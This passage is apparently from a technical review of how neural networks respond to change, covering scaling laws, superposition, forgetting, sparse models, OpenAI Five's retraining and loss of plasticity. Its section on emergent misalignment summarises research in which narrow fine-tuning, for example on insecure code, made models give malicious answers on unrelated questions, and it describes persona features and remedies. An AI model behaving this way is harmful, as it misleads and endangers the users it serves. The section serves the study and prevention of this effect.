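RandOpt's lead on the larger models is partly due to the vote. RandOpt uses 50 answers to each problem, while the other methods in the table use one. When Gan and Isola added voting to the other methods, all three reached about 79% on Countdown with OLMo-3-7B, much closer to RandOpt's 85%. Many of the improvements were also only in formatting. On GSM8K with the 3-billion-parameter model, 19.0% of the test problems were ones that the original model had solved but written in a format that the checker rejected. Another 12.3% were problems that the original model had got wrong and the 50 copies got right.

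### The same gains from a frozen model

In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced RandOpt's gains and then obtained similar ones without changing any parameters (*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*). Before a language model picks a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Dufour and colleagues added a random number to each token's score and used the same numbers at every step of every answer. Each set of random numbers replaced one altered copy of the model, and the selection and voting worked as before.

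On MATH-500, this raised OLMo-3-7B from 63.3% to 81.3%. Changing all the parameters at random gave 74.7% with the same number of candidates (1,000) and 80.7% with 5,000. In a further comparison with 5,000 candidates for both methods, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each method did better in three of the other six. Taking 50 ordinary answers from the unmodified model and choosing the most common one gave 77.7% on MATH-500, so much of the gain did not need random changes.

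Dufour and colleagues also tested the selected copies one at a time. The best copy of OLMo-3-7B beat the original by 11 percentage points on the Countdown problems used for selection, but by only 2.4 points on new ones. A score on 200 problems is noisy, so much of the winner's lead among a thousand or more candidates will usually be luck. On new problems, a sample of the selected copies averaged 69.7%, compared with 69.4% for copies with random changes and no selection. The noisy scores barely separated good changes from lucky ones, so the noise had much the same effect as genetic drift.

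There is therefore little evidence that distinct experts surround large models. The density measurements hold up better, because they involve no voting. Dufour and colleagues explain RandOpt by treating a small change to the parameters as a shift in the token scores. In their tests, this approximation correctly predicted a changed choice of token 90% of the time with noise of 0.001, 47% with 0.004 and 25% with 0.006. Gan and Isola measured density with noise of 0.005, where the approximation mostly fails. They also tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, while Dufour and colleagues' language experiments stop at 7 billion.

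As pretrained models grow, random changes of a given size do not become more harmful, and they seem to become less harmful. This contradicts the prediction that more parameters make helpful changes rarer, but it doesn't show that large improvements are easy to find.

### Skills that the model already has

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, November 2026) suggests why random changes sometimes do help. Gröger and colleagues trained a simple add-on for 18 language models. At each layer, it adds one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state, whatever the input. Across 17 tasks, it raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard add-on that can respond differently to each input, reached 74.5% with about 200 times as many adjustable parameters. Because the simple add-on never varies, the ability to tell one question from another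 must come from the original model. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model already has the skill and needs only a shift in the right direction to use it.

On this view, a random change helps when it gives roughly the right push, which should be more likely when the push can be imprecise. To test this, Gröger and colleagues measured how far they could rescale or rotate the push for each of nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language, before it stopped working. They then tried 300 random changes to each model. The search never found a change that still helped on new examples where the tolerance was narrowest, but found one in 17% of cases where it was widest. This fits the explanation, though success was uncommon even with the widest tolerance.

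They also followed one model, OLMo-2-7B, through its training. After 9 billion tokens of text, the add-on already raised the model's accuracy at classifying texts from 57% to 86%. On science questions, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most frequent answer until training reached 105 billion tokens. The number of parameters stayed the same throughout, so the model became easier to adapt because it had learned more. This counts against the idea that systems become harder to change as they become more capable.

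The advantage is weaker for knowledge a model does not already have. When Gröger and colleagues taught the models an arbitrary letter cipher or lookup table, the part of LoRA's adjustment that is the same for every input kept 74% of the gain. It kept 92% for rules the models could already follow, such as repeating the last word. Adjustments that take little compute mostly bring out what a model learned in pretraining, so the compute needed for pretraining matters more for long-run progress.

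### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's loss to its size, its training data or its compute, meaning the total amount of computation in the run. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 introduced a widely used version:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and its training data become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The study found an α of 0.34 and a β of 0.28 for language models, according to *Predict before you train* (2026), which fits the same formula to models of particle physics. Using ten times as many parameters therefore reduces the second term by about 54%, and using ten times as much data reduces the third by about 48%.

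According to this formula, larger models reach a lower loss after training on the same number of tokens. Their size also doesn't slow later learning, because the reduction in loss from one more token depends on the number of tokens already used (D) but not on the number of parameters (N). If a large and a small model have the same loss, the large one has trained on less text and will gain more from the next token. This is the opposite of a cost of complexity in the number of parameters.

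Each further improvement nevertheless becomes more expensive. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published scaling laws and includes a very close fit with a floor of 0.92 bits per word. The excess loss, meaning the part above the floor, is proportional to 1/C^0.12, where C is the compute. Take a model with a loss of 1.92, so that its excess is 1. To reduce the excess to 0.9, a developer needs (1/0.9)^(1/0.12), or about 2.4, times as much compute. Further cuts of the same size cost more:

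| Loss (bits per word) | Excess loss | Compute, with the first row as 1 | Multiple of the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 1.0 | 1 | |
| 1.82 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1.72 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 1.62 | 0.7 | 20 | 3.0 |
| 1.52 | 0.6 | 71 | 3.6 |
| 1.42 | 0.5 | 322 | 4.6 |

Halving the excess thus takes 322 times as much compute, and halving it again would take another factor of 322.

The fitted exponent depends heavily on whether the fit includes a floor. Without one, the same survey gives an exponent of 0.067 instead of 0.12 and a worse fit. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) likewise found that leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two for the Pythia family of models. The approximate power-law pattern is more secure, and *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found it again in ordinary language models. But the exponents differ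 between experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, cautions that a scaling law describes the range in which researchers measured it and is not a universal theorem.

### Diminishing returns without a cost of complexity

Diminishing returns and the cost of complexity are easy to confuse because both can slow progress as models grow. The cost of complexity concerns how often changes help a system of a given size, and by how much. Researchers can look for it by trying similar changes on small and large systems. A scaling law compares the results of whole training runs, which can show diminishing returns even if every change works as well in a large model as in a small one.

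The two also produce different curves. In Fisher's model without drift, a population whose mutations are always the best size needs the same number of trials each time it halves its distance from the optimum. Adding traits slows every halving by the same factor. Under the scaling law in the table, each halving of the excess loss takes hundreds of times as much compute as the previous one, and the formula has no term for coupling between parts.

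A cost of complexity that grew smoothly with size could still be hidden in the scaling exponent. An additional penalty that appeared only in large models would be easier to notice, because those models would do worse than developers had predicted from small ones. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, so there was no sign of such a penalty over that range.

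Someone who doubts an intelligence explosion can therefore drop the claim about parameters and argue from diminishing returns. That argument depends on how fast compute grows and how much better training methods become, since a scaling law describes how much compute an improvement takes with a particular method but doesn't predict when it will happen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pretraining loss also leaves out part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities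 for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

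## Features that share neurons, and the side effects of changing them

Having many parameters does not seem to make a neural network harder to improve, but coupling between its parts might. One kind of coupling closely resembles pleiotropy. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, so changing one neuron can affect several abilities at once.

### Superposition

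A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image or a mention of a famous person in a text. There are usually far more useful features than neurons. Researchers had long suspected that networks represent the extra features by having features share neurons, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the first clear demonstration of this.

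They treat each feature as a direction. The activations of two neurons, meaning the numbers they output, define a point on a plane. A feature is an arrow in that plane, and a stronger feature moves the point farther along its arrow. The network can read two features without mixing them up if their arrows are at right angles. A layer of m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with m, and superposition uses these extra directions.

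The toy model works as follows:

1. The input x is a list of n feature values, most of them zero.
2. A table of weights, W, compresses the input into m neurons, where m is smaller than n.
3. The network uses the same weights in reverse to reconstruct the input as ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Here b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is one feature's arrow. WᵀW is a table with a row and a column for every feature. Its diagonal entries measure how strongly each feature contributes to its own reading. The off-diagonal entries are the overlaps between arrows, and they measure interference, or how much one feature leaks into the reading of another.

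Training adjusts W and b to make the reconstruction error small. Storing one more feature reduces the error, but the resulting interference increases it. In the model without ReLU, storing more than m features never lowers the total error. ReLU changes this because it removes negative leakage, and a slightly negative b removes small positive leakage as well.

This filtering works best when features are sparse (rarely active), because few then interfere at the same time. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two neurons on five features of differing importance. When all features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones in directions at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

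### Three features in two neurons

A smaller case is easy to work through by hand. Take three equally important features and two neurons. The natural arrangement is a triangle, with three arrows of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The overlap between any two arrows is −1/2, so WᵀW has 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. If b is zero and each active feature has the value 1, the network produces these results:

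| Active features | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1/2, −1/2) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, 1/2, −1) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |

When three features share two neurons, a feature active alone is recovered perfectly, two active at once are recovered at half strength, and three at once disappear. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, the average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving two features a neuron each and always guessing the average value, p, for the third leaves an error of p(1 − p). Sharing is better whenever p is below 1/3. It cuts the error by a factor of 65 at p = 1%, but more than doubles the error at p = 50%.

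Sharing also makes the features harder to change separately. The first neuron takes part in all three features, so it is polysemantic. Raising its activation by 0.2 raises the reading of feature 1 by 0.2 and lowers the other two by 0.1 each. Adjusting both neurons together doesn't avoid this, because the three arrows add up to zero. The changes in the three readings before ReLU therefore also add up to zero, so strengthening one feature always weakens at least one other.

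### Overlap in wider networks

Real networks have thousands of neurons in a layer, which leaves much more room. If v arrows of length 1 share m neurons, the largest overlap between any two of them is at least

√((v − m) / (m(v − 1)))

For three features and two neurons this gives 1/2, so the triangle's largest overlap is the smallest possible. When features greatly outnumber neurons, the limit is close to 1/√m, where m is the number of neurons. Typical overlaps can then be as small as about 0.03 in a layer of 1,024 neurons and 0.016 in a layer of 4,096.

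In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found this pattern in four families of language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated every token in a model's vocabulary as a feature and measured the overlaps between the directions the model uses to predict tokens. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/m.

Their toy model predicts that the part of the loss that depends on model size falls at the same rate. In the real models it fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04), and the Chinchilla scaling law implies an exponent of about 0.88 when rewritten in terms of width. Superposition may therefore explain part of why larger models do better. But Liu and colleagues have not solved their toy model mathematically, and the loss also depends on how well a model's layers process information. They expect the layers' processing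 to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers instead of widening them.

The 1/m pattern should ease the cost of complexity somewhat. Doubling the width halves the average squared overlap, so a change to one feature disturbs each other feature less on average. But a wider network may also store more features. The squared overlaps between one feature and all the others add up to about v/m, which stays constant if the number of features grows in proportion to width and rises if it grows faster. Token counts cannot show how fast the number of features grows, because a larger model does not necessarily have a larger vocabulary.

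### How far the comparison with pleiotropy holds

Superposition and pleiotropy both couple things that would ideally be separate, but they differ in several ways:

| | Pleiotropy in Fisher's model | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part | A gene | A neuron and its weights |
| What it affects | Traits | Features |
| Side effects | Every mutation disturbs every trait | Most overlaps are small |
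| When they do harm | Whenever the trait affects fitness | Mainly when several features are active together |
| Choice of change | Random | Follows the gradient |
| Test of the change | Survival and reproduction of the whole organism | The examples in the loss |

The most important difference is that mutations are random and selection can remove them only afterwards, whereas the gradient combines the good and bad effects of a change before it is made.

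This protection covers only what the loss measures. If a developer fine-tunes the three-feature network on examples that use only feature 1, the slope doesn't reflect effects on features 2 and 3, so nothing stops training from damaging them. Evolution has an advantage here because selection acts on the whole animal. A mutation that improved eyesight but damaged the heart would face selection on both effects.

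### Conflicting gradients

Side effects remain a problem even when the loss measures all of them. Two tasks have conflicting gradients when the best small step for one makes the other worse. In the triangle, moving the activations a small distance along w₁ raises feature 1 by that distance and lowers feature 2 by half as much. Training on both features at once follows the sum of their arrows, w₁ + w₂, which raises each feature only half as fast as its own arrow would. Training on all three at once doesn't move the activations at all, because the three arrows sum to zero.

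Gradient training thus finds the best available compromise but cannot remove the conflict, whereas adding neurons can. In a wide layer, two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so a step for one task barely affects the other. Serious conflict should arise mainly when tasks need opposite changes to the same features. Gan and Isola found that random changes to language models tend to help one task and hurt others. This shows that tasks can conflict, but it is not a measurement of gradients.

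### Forgetting and edits to single facts

A model that learns one task after another often loses earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) explains this through superposition, in which features compete for limited capacity, so training on a new task can make an old feature harder to distinguish from the rest.

Elhage and colleagues measure each feature's share of the neurons. For arrows of length 1, the share is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all features, including itself. In the triangle, each feature has a share of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or two-thirds of a neuron. If a new task adds a fourth equally important feature, the average share falls to at most half a neuron, so the old features lose part of their share even though none of the new training data concerned them.

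It is uncertain how closely real forgetting follows this account. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) tracks single features in a toy network as new tasks arrive, because researchers do not yet understand well which features a network overwrites, when, or why. It also notes that forgetting can be reduced by replay, in which developers mix examples of old tasks into the new training. This fits the explanation above, since replay brings the old abilities back into the loss.

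Similar damage can occur when developers update a single fact, such as the name of a country's president, without retraining the model. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* cites earlier research suggesting that superposition is a primary cause of interference when developers make many such edits to one model.

A rough calculation shows how the damage could build up. Suppose each edit changes a layer of 4,096 neurons along a random direction. One edit then disturbs an unrelated fact by about 1/64 of that fact's strength. The disturbances partly cancel out, so k edits disturb it by about √(k/4,096) of its strength. That is about 16% after 100 edits and 100% after 4,096. Real facts do not have random directions, and an edit would probably do more harm to facts about similar subjects.

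### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that seem unrelated to the training data. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

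*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises the main results of Betley and colleagues. Misaligned answers made up 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions they had preregistered. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the intent implied by the examples mattered more than the code itself.

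Researchers have since found the effect in many models and types of training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) also produced it with reinforcement learning. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered the model's score on the MASK honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. But rates from different experiments are hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the rate can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that a single rate does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

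In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) explain the effect through overlapping features. They argue that when fine-tuning strengthens one feature, it also strengthens harmful features with similar directions, and that the effect is stronger the more similar the directions are. These overlaps are positive, unlike the negative overlaps in the triangle, where strengthening one feature weakens the others.

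If similarity matters, the damage should be worst on questions that the model represents much like the training examples. Li, Dai and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), using 12 combinations of model and training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each of 822 prompts was from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, they had another model score the answers for harm. Answers to more distant prompts tended to be less harmful, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Before fine-tuning, the same models showed almost no correlation (−0.07).

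The correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best result for each model, and both choices tend to make a correlation look stronger. Still, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. These side effects are therefore not random in the way Fisher's mutations are.

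Researchers disagree about whether the model also takes on something like a new character. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that largely controls the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in which removing a small set of persona directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised its rate to as much as 45.4%.

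Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation. When they instructed models to act evil, they found no consistent link between how harmful an answer was and how far its prompt was from the training data. They also identified the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, then removed that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice. This raised the second model's misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing that model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%.

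Both sides may be partly right. In Li and colleagues' models, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, but the directions for insecure code and for other data rewritten as code resembled them much less. The persona experiment used published models trained on bad advice. A shared persona could therefore explain the effect for bad advice without explaining it for code.

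The narrow lesson also seems to be harder to learn than the broad one. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that the generally misaligned solution reaches a lower loss on the training data than the narrow one. They obtained the narrow solution by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's answers. With the penalty, the loss includes side effects that it previously left out, so the gradient reflects them. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the broad solution by changing only the learning schedule, and found no strong example of a better-aligned model with an equally low training loss.

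Other remedies also work well. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified a small set of features that control the misbehaviour and limited how much training strengthened them. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six kinds of training data. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model with a few hundred harmless examples. Developers can therefore repair a side effect easily once they have noticed it, but noticing it may be harder because they have to test behaviour that the training was not meant to change.

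### Fractured and entangled networks

A network with a low loss may also have an internal structure that is hard to build on. Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that ordinary training tends to produce fractured, entangled representations. In a fractured representation, a network stores one concept as several disconnected copies, so improving one copy leaves the others unchanged. In an entangled representation, things that should be independent affect each other.

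Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, users chose the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm changed the chosen networks at random, sometimes adding neurons. Nobody set a target, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

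Kumar and colleagues then gave a network with an equivalent design new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical, but the networks produce them very differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network has no symmetry until its final layer and builds the picture from irregular patterns.

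This difference affects what happens when a single weight changes. In the evolved network, changing one weight might widen the mouth or make the skull wink, but the image still looks like a skull. In the trained network, Kumar and colleagues found only meaningless distortions. Random mutation produced the network that was easier to modify, which counts against the view that gradients simply escape evolution's problems.

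Mutation alone is probably not the reason, however. When earlier researchers used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, it produced networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect that the open-ended search mattered more than the algorithm. Users came across symmetry long before anyone bred a skull image, and later pictures inherited it. Nothing in training a network directly towards the finished skull makes it learn symmetry first.

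Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network that draws a skull is very different from a large language model. They studied small networks that each learned one image, and they picked the weight changes to display by hand, although they published the full set. Their evidence on language models is indirect. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it had no single procedure for addition. GPT-4 gets the sum right, but it is unclear whether the larger model uses one procedure or just covers more cases. More varied data might also remove the problem. Gröger and colleagues found that a language model became easier to adapt as it trained, which is a reason to think that fracturing does not get steadily worse.

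*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) concludes that Picbreeder networks resist forgetting better than fractured ones. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) finds that well-separated features can emerge in other networks too, but only within a narrow range of depths and numbers of connections. If so, network design may matter as much as the search method.

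Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, showed that gradient training can also produce more orderly networks. They train a second network to compress the main network's activations through a narrow bottleneck and reconstruct them, and they add the reconstruction error to the main network's loss. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the added loss pushes the main network towards them. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular internal patterns. Two of the researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had also worked on the Picbreeder comparison.

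They also tested the method on division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Small transformers usually memorise the training problems first and learn to solve new ones much later, a delay known as grokking. The fastest version of the method reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth as many steps as standard training with weight decay, which keeps weights small. This count excludes the work of training the second network. The version that regulates each neuron's pattern across all inputs is impractical for large domains, but Sheppard and colleagues propose another that should scale better.

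### Weight-sparse models

A more direct way to separate features is to give each neuron fewer connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code and set most of the weights to zero after each training step, keeping only the largest in each table. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

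The OpenAI team then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar loss. The circuit for quotation marks needed only 12 parts and 9 connections. Deleting a circuit's parts badly damaged performance on its task, while disabling everything else left performance intact.

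*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that many of the remaining weights each have an understandable role, which is not true of dense models. Smaller and clearer circuits should make it easier to change one ability without harming others. But circuit size does not show how much less damage fine-tuning would do, and some neurons in the sparse models still serve several purposes, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

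Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Under the scaling law in which excess loss is proportional to 1/C^0.12, where C is compute, a developer who used that extra compute on a dense model could reduce its excess loss by 42% to 56%. Better software and training methods could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They also had difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

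Developers who want the most capable model for their money therefore have a reason to accept shared neurons. Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. Adding neurons eases the trade-off between capability and interpretability. When Gao and colleagues did this while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, the models became both more capable and easier to interpret.

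Gao and colleagues also tried to get some of the benefit without giving up dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with connections called bridges that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In one test, they found the part of the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, changed its value and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to use a single quotation mark to close text that had opened with a double one.

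## Retraining from scratch

A developer whose model has become entangled can discard it and train a new one from random weights instead of untangling it. No lineage of organisms can do this. Every animal grows afresh from a single cell, but it follows a genome copied from its parents, and all of its ancestors had to survive and reproduce with the genomes they had. An arrangement can therefore persist after the reason for it has gone. The nerve that controls a giraffe's voice box runs down the neck into the chest, loops around an artery near the heart and goes back up, because that was a short route in its fish-like ancestors, which had no necks.

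When developers retrain a model from scratch, the new weights don't inherit the particular way features shared neurons in the old model, or the traces of abandoned experiments. The developers keep the training data, the code, the tests and the recipe (settings such as the network's size and the order of the training stages), but they have to pay for the whole training run again.

### OpenAI Five and Rerun

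OpenAI tried both patching and restarting on the same problem in 2018 and 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. It trained by reinforcement learning, playing 80% of its games against itself and the rest against older versions.

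During training, the game's publisher released new versions, and the team kept adding inputs, actions and neurons. Retraining from scratch after each change would have taken too long, so the team used a method they called surgery, which alters a network while preserving its skill. To add an input, such as the time until certain monsters appear, they connected it to the network with weights of zero. The network at first played exactly as before, and training then moved the weights away from zero if the input helped. Over ten months, the team performed more than twenty surgeries, and the network grew from 43 million to 159 million parameters.

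Surgery worked much better for adding parts than for removing them. Deleting parameters usually changes how a network behaves, so the team left obsolete inputs in OpenAI Five and fixed them at constant values. One leftover was a set of 128 numbers from an abandoned experiment. While debugging a failed surgery, a team member found that setting them all to zero improved the agent, which then won about 55% of its games against the unmodified version. Training had not produced this improvement, and Berner and colleagues could not explain why zero was special.

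Some changes also disturbed the agent's other behaviour. A hand-written rule originally controlled buyback, which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero. When the team gave the network control of buyback, the network made worse choices than the rule, and the agent began adapting its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback. The team avoided the problem by slowly increasing the share of games that included the change.

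On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then played 7,257 games against members of the public and won 99.4%, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that its opponents abandoned.

The team next trained a second agent, called Rerun, from random weights, using the final version of the game and the code:

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the project | 10 months | 2 months |
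| Surgeries | More than 20 | None |
| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | 770 ± 50 at the OG match, 820 ± 50 at the end | 150 ± 5 |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The figures cover only parameter updates, which made up about 30% of the cost of training.

Rerun used less than a fifth of OpenAI Five's compute, but this overstates how much extra compute patching required. OpenAI Five spent months on older versions of the game and on settings that turned out to be poor, and Rerun benefited from what the team had learned. The final skill levels are better evidence of patching's effect. OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached, and Rerun was still improving when the team stopped it. But each method had only one full run, and Rerun also had a simpler schedule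 of settings, so the old weights may not be the whole reason for the gap.

Restarting after every change would have been a bad policy, because twenty runs like Rerun would have taken 40 months and 3,000 petaflop/s-days, nearly four times as much compute as OpenAI Five. Patching the agent during development, known as surgery, and restarting once at the end took 970 petaflop/s-days. Berner and colleagues see little need for surgery when the developers understand the problem well from the start.

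### Loss of plasticity

A patched model might level off because of loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning new things after long training. This differs from forgetting, which affects what the network has already learned. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) reported an early sign of the problem. In its experiments, a network trained on one half of a set of images and then the other did worse on new images than a network that started from random weights. Training in sequence did not significantly harm logistic regression, a simple model whose loss surface has a single valley.

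*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested much longer sequences. In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish thousands of pairs of object types, such as cats and houses, one pair after another. It classified up to 88% of new images correctly on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, it did little or no better than a linear model, which has no useful hidden layers.

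In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues directly compared continued training with retraining from scratch. They taught a network to recognise 100 kinds of object, adding five at a time while continuing to train on the earlier ones. At first, the network did better than one retrained from scratch on the same images, because its earlier learning helped. After 40 kinds it started to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

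Plasticity can decline even when the task stays the same. Dohare and colleagues used PPO, the method that trained OpenAI Five, to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk. Its performance improved for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million the robot failed in every attempt. Loss of plasticity could therefore have held back OpenAI Five, although Berner and colleagues did not test for it.

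Inside the affected networks, the weights had grown, many neurons had become almost inactive, and the remaining neurons had become more alike. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small amount of random replacement to ordinary gradient training:

1. After each gradient step, the algorithm estimates how useful each neuron is from the size of its output and of its outgoing weights.
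2. Every so often, it picks the least useful neuron in a layer and gives it new random incoming weights.
3. It sets the neuron's outgoing weights to zero, so that the new neuron does not disturb what the network already does.
4. It protects the new neuron from replacement for a set number of steps, which gives it time to become useful.

In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the algorithm replaced about one of the 512 neurons in the last layer every 200 steps. This was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues compare the process to variation and selection in evolution, and conclude that gradient descent needs a random component to keep learning indefinitely. Their own results are slightly less conclusive, because L2 regularisation, which pulls weights towards zero without adding randomness, kept the network improving over at least 5,000 pairs of objects. It worked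 less well for the walking robot, where the weights became too small.

### Plasticity in language models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks that classify images or control simulated robots. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained the models on eight languages in rotation, switching every 5 billion tokens. At regular intervals, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and measured how quickly the copy learned.

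Training on other languages first made Vietnamese easier to learn, then harder. The turning point came later in larger models. Measured in blocks of 5 billion tokens, it was at about

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by about 77%. The formula puts the turning point at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. It is risky to extend it much further, because the largest model in the experiment was less than a twentieth of that size and several of the points do not fit the curve well.

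The estimate has some support at a billion parameters. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared two versions of OLMo-1B after training both to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers attribute this to the parameters becoming more sensitive to changes of any kind as pretraining goes on.

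This sensitivity resembles evolution's cost of complexity, but it grows with the length of training rather than with the number of parameters. It is compatible with Gröger and colleagues' finding that OLMo-2-7B became easier to adapt as it trained, since adaptation can improve for a long time before it declines. The declines in language models have been small so far, with Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measuring changes of only a few per cent in many cases, compared with the collapse of the walking robot.

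They also found the decline when the models trained on all eight languages at once, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause. None of the symptoms they measured inside the models, including inactive neurons and larger weights, fully explained it. They suggested stronger limits on the weights or resetting inactive neurons, but did not test either in these models.

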